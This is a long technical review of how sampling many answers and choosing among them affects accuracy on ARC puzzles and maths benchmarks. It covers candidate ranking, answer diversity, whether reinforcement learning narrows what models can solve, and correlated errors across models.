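Lee and colleagues tested the method on 1D-ARC, a version of ARC with a single row of cells. Each task had one example pair and three test inputs, and all three outputs had to be right. They first looked at 124 tasks where some fitting programs were right and others were wrong. A randomly chosen fitting program solved 24.0% of these tasks, direct prediction by GPT-4.1 solved 41.9%, and the combined method solved 71.8%.

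This comparison favours the combined method, because the right answer was always among its candidates. The method also used a stronger model to choose an answer than to write the programs, and a single example fits more possible rules than the usual three do. On all the 1D-ARC tasks, with programs generated the same way, the method still raised accuracy from 16.7% to 49.4%. But direct prediction can only choose among the programs' outputs, so it can't solve a task if every program is wrong.

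## When do extra candidate grids help, and when do they hurt?

Extra candidate grids help if the ranker can find the right one among them. Otherwise they add nothing, and they hurt if the ranker picks a new wrong grid over a correct one it already had. *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) has some of the most detailed measurements. It tests eight ways of generating candidates, each with four ways of ranking them, on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with two guesses per task. The model writes grids directly, without programs or written reasoning. Barbadillo adapted an earlier version, which won the 2024 contest.

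### Finding every probable grid

Random sampling often produces the same grid twice, and sometimes a very improbable one. Franzen and colleagues instead used a depth-first search, which finds every grid whose probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 9%, it works like this:

1. The model computes the probability of each colour for the next cell.
2. Software multiplies each of these by the probability of the cells so far, and drops any continuation that falls below 9%.
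3. The search follows one surviving continuation to the end of the grid, then returns to the latest fork and follows the next, until none remain.

Dropping a partial grid once its probability falls below the threshold doesn't exclude any complete grid that would have met it. Each further cell multiplies the probability by 1 or less, so the probability can't rise again.

Suppose a model is certain of every cell except two. It gives the first cell a 60% chance of being blue, 35% red and 5% green, and the second an 80% chance of one colour and 20% of another. The search drops green at once. It keeps both grids with blue (48% and 12%) and the more likely grid with red (28%), but drops the other red grid (7%).

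The grids from one search are all different, so their probabilities add up to at most 100%, and no more than 11 of them can exceed 9%. The search took about nine and a half hours for all 400 tasks on one graphics card, the same as greedy decoding, whereas drawing four random samples at a time took almost 40 hours.

A search that keeps only grids above a probability threshold can also return no candidates. If the model assigns 99% probability to its top choice for each cell, even the most probable 20 × 20 grid has a probability of only about 1.8% (0.99^400), so a 9% threshold would exclude every grid.

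### Ranking grids by a product

The system runs the search on 16 augmented views of each puzzle, which are versions whose answers change in a known way. It uses each of a grid's eight orientations under rotation and reflection twice, with different random recolourings and a different order of examples. Software then reverses these changes and merges identical grids. With the 9% threshold, an average of 9.3 different candidates per task remain.

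Changing the view matters because the model writes cells in a fixed order, so rotating the puzzle changes which cells it writes first. A cell that is hard to predict at the start of a grid may be easy once the model has written its neighbours.

The same model then ranks the candidates. It transforms each candidate to fit each of 16 further views and computes how probable the resulting grid is as an answer there. Franzen and colleagues combined each candidate's 16 probabilities in four ways, taking the highest, the lowest, the sum or the product. An example with four views shows how the choice of method can matter.

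| | Probability in each view | Highest | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.801 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Grid B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0081 |

Scoring by the highest value or the sum favours grid A, while scoring by the lowest value or the product favours grid B. A probability near zero in one view removes only that view's contribution from the sum, but it shrinks the whole product. Grid A is twice as probable as B in each of three views, a combined factor of 8 in its favour, but this is outweighed by the fourth view, where it is 300 times less probable.

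There is also a mathematical argument for the product. Write g(s) for the geometric mean of a grid's probabilities in m views:

g(s) = (P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₘ(s))^(1/m).

Ranking grids by their geometric mean g gives the same order as ranking them by the product. To turn g into probabilities, we divide by Z, its sum over all possible grids. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1, so Z is at most 1. Dividing by Z therefore never lowers the right grid's probability below its geometric mean, and Z gets smaller as the views disagree more. Franzen and colleagues prove a more general version, which compares the combined probabilities with the average view but doesn't guarantee that the right grid ranks first.

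Suppose two views of a puzzle each give the right grid a probability of 40% and a wrong grid 60%. If the wrong grids differ and each has zero probability in the other view, multiplying the probabilities across views eliminates both, and the right grid rises to 100% after rescaling. If both views favour the same wrong grid, it still ranks first. Multiplying can therefore remove mistakes that depend on how the puzzle is presented, but not a misread rule that looks convincing in every view. It can also eliminate a right grid if one view gives it a probability near zero.

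### What happened as the candidates multiplied

The table shows six of the eight ways of generating grids. Even "greedy" makes 16 attempts, one from each view, and the other methods also ran on all 16 views.

| Method, per view | Different grids per task | Coverage | Accuracy by highest | Accuracy by sum | Accuracy by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 6.7 | 70.8% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 67.6% |
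| Four random samples | 17.6 | 77.3% | 63.5% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Beam search, four beams | 34.7 | 79.0% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| Depth-first search, 20% | 4.9 | 73.5% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Depth-first search, 9% | 9.3 | 76.0% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| Depth-first search, 0.5% | 84.7 | 83.5% | 63.3% | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Coverage rose by 8.2 points when beam search with four beams replaced greedy decoding. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points when grids were ranked by the product of the probabilities, but fell by 1.4 points with the highest single probability and by 1.1 points with the sum. The extra candidates therefore helped one ranking method and seemed to hurt two others. Ranking by the highest single probability is most vulnerable to overrated candidates, because a grid can win with a high probability in only one view.

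The falls are weak evidence, since 1.4 points is about six tasks. If 20 tasks had changed between solved and unsolved by chance, a net change of six or more in either direction would happen about a quarter of the time. When selecting by highest probability, accuracy also fell by 1.0 point when random samples per view went from two to four, and by 1.2 points when beams went from two to four. But these comparisons add little evidence because they all use the same tasks and the same model.

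It is much clearer that the extra coverage barely improved accuracy. Lowering the search threshold from 9% to 0.5% gave 30 more tasks a correct candidate, but with the product ranking, the system solved only about one more task. At the 9% threshold, it had solved 94% of the tasks that had a correct candidate. At that rate, the 30 tasks would have added about 28 solutions.

A likely reason is that the same model generates and ranks the candidates. Every grid that the lower threshold added had a probability under 9% in each of the 16 views used to generate it. The model usually gives those grids low scores again when it ranks them, whether they are right or wrong. This would also explain why 75 extra grids per task did so little damage. A separate ranker that makes different errors might recover more of the right grids, but it might also overrate more of the wrong ones.

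The first few extra candidates helped far more than the rest. Moving from greedy decoding to the 9% search added fewer than three grids per task and raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while the next 75 grids raised it by only 0.2 points. Choosing is also fairly easy with so few candidates. The 94% is close to the 95% that Moghe and Chin recovered from at most five programs per task, although they could score those programs on the example pairs.

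Franzen and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed, adding one part at a time.

| System | Llama, 3 billion parameters | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With one grid from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With ranking by the product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| With depth-first search at 9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

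The larger model gained the most, 26 points, from test-time training, which improves the model instead of adding candidates. It gained another 18 points from replacing two samples with one grid from each of 16 views and submitting the two to which the model gave the highest probability, so extra candidates clearly helped even with a simple ranker. Better ranking then added 5 points, and the search added 4. The gains might differ if the changes were added in another order, and the researchers tuned the threshold on a public set of tasks, so the last few points may be slightly overstated.

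### A hundred and eighty candidates per task

A later system had many more candidates, and choosing among them was harder. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LongT5 with about 200 million parameters, a fortieth as many as the 8-billion model, and scored 27% on the contest leaderboard for the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the contest's top score as 24%, but on a different, fully private set.

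The system generates about 180 candidates per task, using a beam search with ten beams on different views. It then picks two:

1. Hand-written rules reject grids that can't be right, for example because they have the wrong shape or colours. This removes 35 to 55% of the candidates and about 1% of the correct ones.
2. Software keeps the half of the remaining grids that occurred most often.
3. The model scores these in all eight orientations and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same order as multiplying them. The top two become the guesses.

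The first step is a partial check on directly written grids. The example pairs often reveal enough about the correct grid's size and colours to reject many wrong grids, though they can't confirm that a grid is right.

To see what each part contributed, the team changed one part at a time and ran each version five times on 177 puzzles of their own.

| Version | Coverage before the rules | Accuracy, two guesses |
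|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| Random sampling at temperature 1 | 58.1% | 45.1% |
| Full system, with beam search | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| Ranking by number of occurrences | 68.2% | 41.7% |
| No rules to reject grids | 69.8% | 32.0% |

Beam search found a correct grid for about 36 more puzzles than greedy decoding, but the system solved only six more. Ranking grids by how often they occurred, a form of voting, did worse than scoring them across orientations. Full beam search with the voting ranker did slightly worse than greedy decoding with the orientation ranker.

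The last row is the strongest direct evidence that wrong grids can lower accuracy. Removing the rules left coverage almost unchanged, but accuracy fell by 14 points, or about 25 puzzles. The five runs of each version differed by much less than that. The invalid grids must have outranked correct ones, even though the ranker compared eight orientations. Grid size may be part of the reason, because a grid that is too small has fewer cells and so fewer probabilities to multiply. This can give it a higher score than a correct grid with many slightly uncertain cells.

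This experiment shows what happens when the same pool contains more bad grids. It doesn't show that drawing more samples hurts, because both versions generated candidates in the same way. In the full system, with the rules in place, generating more candidates still raised accuracy a little.

The right grid often ranked just below the top two. In the team's best run, two guesses solved 46% of the puzzles and five guesses solved 56%, while coverage, the share of puzzles for which the right grid was generated at all, was about 68%. The right grid ranked third, fourth or fifth on 10% of the puzzles, and on about another 12% it ranked lower or had already been dropped.

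Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues also tried searching with a probability threshold, as Franzen and colleagues had. With a threshold of 10 to 17%, the search ran two to three times faster than beam search, but accuracy dropped significantly. Even with a threshold of 1%, it did slightly worse. Very improbable candidates can be useful, because beam search sometimes found the right grid in a single orientation, at a probability of only 0.1%, and the other orientations then lifted it into the top two. Such candidates may matter more for a small model working on the larger ARC-AGI-2 grids, where slight uncertainty about many cells can push even the best grid below the threshold.

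### How good is the evidence that extra grids hurt?

Few experiments directly measure whether drawing more whole grids lowers accuracy. In one of them, by Franzen and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with two of the rankers, but the falls involve only a handful of tasks. The LongT5 test without rules shows a large loss, but it changed the filter rather than the number of samples.

A third study, *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)* (Khandalkar, Shinde and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. This evidence is often too indirect to help, because it measures the success of single attempts, not coverage. The study also used just seven tasks, chosen because GPT-4o solved each of them more than half the time, so extra randomness had more room to lower accuracy than to raise it.

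Extra candidate grids helped the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that predicts all the cells of a grid together instead of one by one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved 29.25% of the 400 public tasks with one prediction per puzzle and 40.00% with a majority vote over 1,000 augmented views, with a single guess in both cases. Extra grids can therefore help a lot without a learned ranker, if the mistakes change with the view while the right answer stays the same. The comparison included only one view and 1,000, so accuracy could have peaked somewhere in between.

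Whether variety helps can also depend on how hard the puzzle is. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared the same network with a variant of equal size, using about 880 views per test grid and ranking the answers by votes. The variant produced about 340 different grids per puzzle, against 267 for the original. Its top 1,000 included the right grid for 69.75% of puzzles, against 65.5% for the original. But with one guess the two were about level, at 40.5% and 40.75%.

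That tie combines two opposite effects. On easier puzzles, where the right grid received at least 15% of the votes, the original did 4.6 points better with one guess, because its votes were more concentrated on an answer that was already ahead. On harder puzzles, the variant did 4.9 points better with five guesses, because a wrong answer was less likely to crowd out the right one. The two networks are built differently, so variety may not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern fits how voting works, since spreading the votes helps only when the leading answer is wrong.

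### What changes when the model reasons first

OpenAI's o3-preview gained far more from extra samples than the direct-output systems did. In December 2024, ARC Prize scored it on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024. The costs below use the later o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens because the preview never went on sale.

| Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
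|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

The extra samples roughly halved the failures, and did so again on the 400 public tasks, where the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. This is good evidence that more samples helped, since the model was the same in both tests. But only two settings were tested, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain would have come from the first hundred samples.

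Both tests averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample. Even a full-sized grid needs only about 900, so nearly all of the output must have been reasoning. Reasoning can change the value of extra samples in two ways.

When a model writes a grid directly, one bad random choice in any cell ruins the answer. When it reasons first, most of the random choices fall in the text where it works out the rule, and differently worded reasoning can still lead to the same grid. In ARC Prize's report, François Chollet suggests that o3 searches among programs written in ordinary language and then carries them out itself. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so this is a guess.

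A selector can also evaluate the reasoning that accompanies a grid. But reasoning is a much weaker basis for checking than code, because software can't run it on the example pairs. As ARC Prize points out, another model has to judge it, and that model can make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

How o3-preview chose among its 1,024 answers isn't public either. ARC Prize's later post, *We tested every major AI reasoning system*, describes the general technique as running many chains of thought and then taking a vote or reaching some other consensus. The preview's high scores also had causes besides sampling. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had included 75% of an ARC-AGI-1 dataset in its training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, but it was a different model with less computing power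 per question, so its scores can't be used to estimate what the preview's extra samples contributed.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a more open test of selection. The system collects up to 29 answers per test grid from several leading models, which work from text, from images or by writing code. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges, each reading all the answers and their reasoning and picking the best two. On 167 public test grids, this method solved seven more than a majority vote over the same answers. Judging accounted for only 13% of the total cost.

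Land had first tried asking a judge whether each answer's reasoning was logical, but this failed because logical reasoning can still follow a rule that fits only the examples. Looking for themes that recurred across answers favoured the majority, which was often wrong on the hardest tasks. Comparing everything at once worked better. However, the gain of seven test grids is modest, and Land tuned the system on these same public tasks. Some of the candidates also come from code, so the result doesn't only reflect grids that a model writes directly.

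The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids. Of the 39 failures, 22 had no correct answer among the candidates and 17 had one that the judges passed over. Choosing better among the candidates could have fixed at most those 17. The other 22 needed either a correct candidate or a judge that could build a correct answer from partly correct ones, which a judge did once.

On easy puzzles, agreement among the answers was a good sign that they were correct. The system stopped early when the first eight answers largely agreed, and it was right on 36 of those 37 test grids. The exception was a puzzle with a legend that matched symbols to colours. Every model applied the legend as in the examples, but it was inverted in the test grid.

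## How different are many samples from one model?

Answers can all agree and still be wrong, as on the puzzle with the inverted legend. Even samples drawn independently from one model can be nearly identical if the model's probability is concentrated on very similar answers. The effective number of answers measures this concentration. It differs from the effective number of samples, which measures how precisely a set of samples estimates average accuracy.

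### The effective number of answers

The effective number of answers is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. That sum is the chance that two samples match, since an answer with probability p appears in both samples with probability p².

The effective number of answers is one divided by the probability that two samples match. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five answers, two samples match one time in five, so the effective number is 5. If it gives 90% to one answer and 1% to each of ten others, the probability of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.811, so the effective number is only about 1.2, even though eleven answers are possible.

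The measure doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%, and compare two ways of dividing the other 70%.

| Wrong answers | Effective answers | Coverage, 20 samples | A vote settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 70% | 1.7 | 99.9% | the wrong answer |
| Seventy, with 1% each | 10.3 | 99.9% | the right answer |

Variety among wrong answers helps when the final answer is chosen by vote, but it doesn't affect coverage, which depends only on the right answer's probability. Variety raises coverage only if it makes right answers more likely on problems where they are rare.

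Bay and Yearick found a median of about thirteen effective answers in the 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from the small Llama model. A low number can be a sign of skill, because a model that is usually right must have far fewer effective answers. If it gives the correct answer 90% of the time, for example, the number is at most about 1.2.

### The effective number of samples

Suppose that researchers want to estimate a model's accuracy from n answers to each problem. They mark a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. Let s be the average mark, and let r be the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same problem. The derivation has four steps:

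1. A single mark has variance s(1 − s).
2. The sum of n marks has n such variances, plus a covariance of r × s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The total is n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r].
3. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right answers, s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.
4. With m uncorrelated marks, the variance would be s(1 − s)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

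This m is the effective number of samples. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Bay and Yearick took the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in the same household tending to give similar answers.

Independent attempts at a single problem are uncorrelated, but attempts become correlated when researchers pool problems of different difficulty. If a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50% and the correlation r is 0.64. After one right answer, a second answer to the same problem is right 82% of the time, because the problem is probably one of the easy ones.

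For the Llama 3 models in Brown and colleagues' experiments, Bay and Yearick measured r between 0.41 and 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH. No matter how many answers the models gave to a problem, they were worth only about two independent ones for estimating average accuracy. Across five runs of 256 samples each on one problem, r was about 0.0007, which is what independent sampling should produce.

Testing more problems improves an estimate of a model's accuracy more than sampling more answers to each problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% of MATH problems right per try, with a correlation of r = 0.48 between tries at the same problem. One try at each of 128 problems estimates that accuracy with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Ten thousand tries at each problem reduce the error only to 2.7 points, the same as one try at each of 267 problems. The remaining error comes from the choice of problems,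 so it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those 128.

None of this limits coverage. The same model covered 98% of the MATH problems with 10,000 samples, but would have covered only 47% if those samples were no more useful than two for finding a right answer. On a single problem, r can be near zero even when the samples are nearly identical, because a model that almost always repeats one wrong answer has the same low success rate in every run.

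### What preference tuning does to variety

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then on judgements of which answers people prefer. A common form of preference tuning gives preferred answers a higher reward and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

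Even a mild preference can remove most of the variety this way. Suppose two answers start equally likely, one scores 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1. The odds of the preferred answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so its probability goes from 50% to 95%.

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested how such sameness limits voting. They drew 64 answers to each of 250 prompts from three small assistant models. Free text has no final answer to count, so software grouped the answers by meaning and submitted the most central one from the largest group. On 50 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. On open-ended requests, it added at most 0.3 points on a judge model's scale of 1 to 10.

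The samples differed little on the open-ended requests. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct opened all 64 answers the same way, and 98% of them fell into one group. The largest group held a median of 97% of this model's answers, which means at most about 1.06 effective answers. The base model's median was 38%. Answers from a 7-billion-parameter assistant were just as uniform, though the researchers checked it on only 20 prompts.

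Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the sameness to instruction tuning, citing earlier work by Kirk and colleagues (2024) that found a similar loss of diversity. They acknowledge that their own comparison can't isolate the cause, because the base model was also less competent and ran without the chat format. Grouping by meaning can also put together answers that share a template but differ in content. They describe the comparison as using eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can't give a median share of 97%, so the two models may have had different numbers of samples.

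Variety alone didn't help. Voting over the base model's answers gave worse results than a single answer from the assistant. Raising the assistant's temperature to 1.5 lowered the score by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 of that. Voting needs answers that are both varied and good, and these small models rarely produced such answers to open-ended requests.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can reach?

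Developers also train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful tries more probable. This raises single-try accuracy, but does it let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't add reasoning capacity. They compared the coverage (pass@k) curves of base models with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models were ahead with a few samples, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, over the course of training, tested on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

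| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model covered about 43 fewer problems than before, although its single-try accuracy had almost tripled. The early decline is less convincing, because when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, coverage ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six slightly above the base model's coverage.

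They also compared which problems each model could solve. Of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one new problem but no longer solved four that the base model could. Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model.

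### How a gain in accuracy can cost coverage

Both changes can happen together. Suppose a model can use two methods. Method A solves 80% of the problems, and method B solves only the other 20%. Before training, the model uses A 60% of the time. Training rewards A more often, until the model uses it 99% of the time.

| | One try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 99.9% | 100% |
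| After training | 79% | 82% | 93% |

Liu proved a general version in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). If each method is the only way to solve some of the problems, any shift that raises single-try accuracy must make some problem harder to solve. If the losses fall on the problems the base model solved least often, it will overtake the trained model with enough samples.

The title is broader than the theorem, because the model can shift towards a third method without losing anything if that method works on nearly every problem. Liu's model also only moves probability between existing methods, so it can't show whether real training creates new ones.

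Training also misses solutions that are too rare to appear in its samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups for that problem contain no right answer. The model learns nothing from those groups, while updates on easier problems keep changing the same network. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this is why performance falls most on rarely solved problems.

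Zhou's experiments are less convincing than the argument. The results for the base model and the first training run exactly match Yue and colleagues' published figures, even though Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps and the matching figures are from 150 steps, so they may not be an independent replication. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, that the hardest problems provide no reward to learn from. It reports that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the training problems, can often raise coverage even with many samples.

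### Was the base model guessing?

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was that a base model may reach right answers through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a try as successful only if its answer was right and a judge model accepted its reasoning (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of samples up to 1,024.

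This shows that the base models seemed to solve some problems only through lucky guesses, as Yona and colleagues' guessing experiment had suggested, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The judge required complete reasoning, so it may have rejected sound solutions from the base model that skipped steps. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same crossover on programming problems, where guessing is a much weaker explanation.

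Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning, but their evidence for it is weaker. They showed that the base model gives fairly high probability to the tokens in the trained model's solutions, but they tested only two problems this way. Their measure is also an average per token. If the base model gives each token 1% less probability than the trained model does, it is about 23,000 times less likely to produce a given solution of 1,000 tokens. This doesn't prove that the reasoning is new, because many other texts could express the same idea, but the base model might never produce the full solution even if each token is predictable.

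### Newer results, and what changes with agents

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised single-try accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered coverage with 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. These coverage figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the loss may be a single problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that on factual questions, trained models led clearly with up to 64 samples but the gap narrowed towards 256, as expected if training makes known facts easier to recall rather than adding new ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both single-try accuracy and coverage with 32 tries on GSM8K.

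The clearest gains in coverage come from agents that use tools over many steps. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that a trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of samples. Fine-tuning on worked examples from the same training data reduced coverage, which they take as evidence that the gain came from the agent's own exploration. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to overtake the trained ones.

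In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that their trained agents also stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. They attribute this to better recovery from mistakes rather than to better choices at every step. In the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of cases on a programming task and 43% in a simple navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%.

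Recovering from mistakes more reliably can greatly increase coverage on long tasks. Suppose a task requires recovering from five mistakes. If each recovery succeeds 20% of the time, an attempt succeeds 0.03% of the time, and there is only a 3% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. If training raises the success rate of each recovery to 50%, an attempt succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts almost always succeeds. This advantage depends on having time to recover. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps, the trained agents' lead shrank, and they sometimes did worse.

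Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence that it does is strongest for long training on mathematics problems with one-shot answers, and even there the loss matters only to a user who can check hundreds of samples. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the base model scored 5 points higher than the trained model for such a user, while the trained model scored 18 points higher for someone submitting a single unchecked answer.

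Training a model on data it didn't generate can also increase its coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, so switching models may not avoid an error that one model keeps repeating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models on one collection of tests, and 99.9% for two models from different companies with no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make a group's errors more varied.

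The formula for effective samples also applies to a panel of models. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The judges' nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent votes.

Shared errors can make a vote among many models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

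Mixing models still seems to help coverage. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) took 181 factual questions that a smaller fine-tuned model had always got wrong and drew five samples from each of three other models. Together, the three covered 46.4% of the questions, while the best of them alone covered 33.2%. The comparison is unequal because the mixture had fifteen samples and the single model had five. But the best model missed 10 questions that only one of the others solved, which suggests that the models encode different facts.

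Turning that coverage into accuracy was harder. On the full set of 500 questions, a vote that included eight additional models got 44.6% right, slightly below the 46.2% that one model, Phi-4, achieved with a single answer. Using a second model selectively worked better. Phi-4 answered each question five times, and if fewer than four answers agreed, the system sent the question to GPT-OSS-20B. This solved 55.2% of the questions, compared with 49.6% for a vote over Phi-4's five answers alone. Sending the same share of questions to GPT-OSS-20B at random solved 52.4%, so about half of the gain came from using a second model and the rest from choosing questions where Phi-4's answers disagreed.

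## Does making the attempts differ on purpose raise the limit?

The simplest way to make samples differ is to raise the temperature, but that also makes the average sample worse, and Ahmed and Elafifi found that voting recovered little of the loss. Researchers have therefore tried to get variety with less loss of quality by changing the prompt, altering the input or picking a varied set from a large pool. Judging each method requires weighing how much it makes the answers differ against how it affects the quality of a single answer.

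### Why several prompts can beat one

Suppose a benchmark has two equally common kinds of problem. Prompt A solves the first kind 10% of the time and never solves the second, and prompt B does the reverse. Fifty tries with prompt A solve 99.5% of the first kind at least once and none of the second, or about 50% overall. If a coin flip picks the prompt for each try, every problem has a 5% chance of being solved per try, and fifty tries solve 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, at least once. A single try is right 5% of the time on average in both cases, so the whole gain comes from varying the prompt.

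If prompt B solves nothing, the coin flip wastes half the tries. Coverage of the first kind then falls from 99.5% to 92%, with no gain on the second.

Let f be the chance that a try fails on a given problem, which depends on the prompt. If all n tries use the same prompt, the chance that they all fail is f^n. If each try uses a prompt picked at random, that chance is (average f)^n, which is never larger than the average of f^n over the prompts. Mixed prompts therefore cover at least as many problems as the same prompts do on average when each is used alone. They are not guaranteed to beat the best single prompt, and Greenblatt's mix of four on ARC puzzles did not.

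Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, give two conditions under which mixing should beat the original prompt. On every solvable problem, the failure rate must differ noticeably between prompts. And no prompt may be much worse overall than the original. In their theorem, the benefit grows at least in proportion to

μ² × n / (1 + ε),

where μ is the average deviation of log f between prompts, and ε limits how much higher than the original's any prompt's overall failure rate may be.

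The theorem as printed overstates the benefit of mixing prompts. The two-prompt example meets both conditions, so according to the theorem the mixture should fail on less than 0.3% of problems after 50 tries, but it fails on 8%. The formula leaves out the problems that the original prompt can never solve, even though a mixture needs many tries to solve those too. The two conditions are still a sensible guide to choosing prompts.

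### How much varied prompts gained

Wang and colleagues varied prompts in three main ways:

- **Fixed additions.** Software adds a role ("innovator", "mentor") or an instruction about style, such as writing the program in small reusable parts. The additions come from a short list and don't depend on the question.
- **Ideas.** A model first suggests many ways to solve the question, and each try gets a different suggestion.
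- **Rewording.** A model restates the question, or translates it into Chinese and back.

As a control, they added lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They drew 100 answers per problem from GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.6. The table shows coverage with ideas from GPT-4o-mini alone and with ideas from a pool of four models that included it.

| Benchmark | Plain sampling | Own ideas | Ideas from four models |
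|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 200 multiple-choice questions | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH, 100 problems | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
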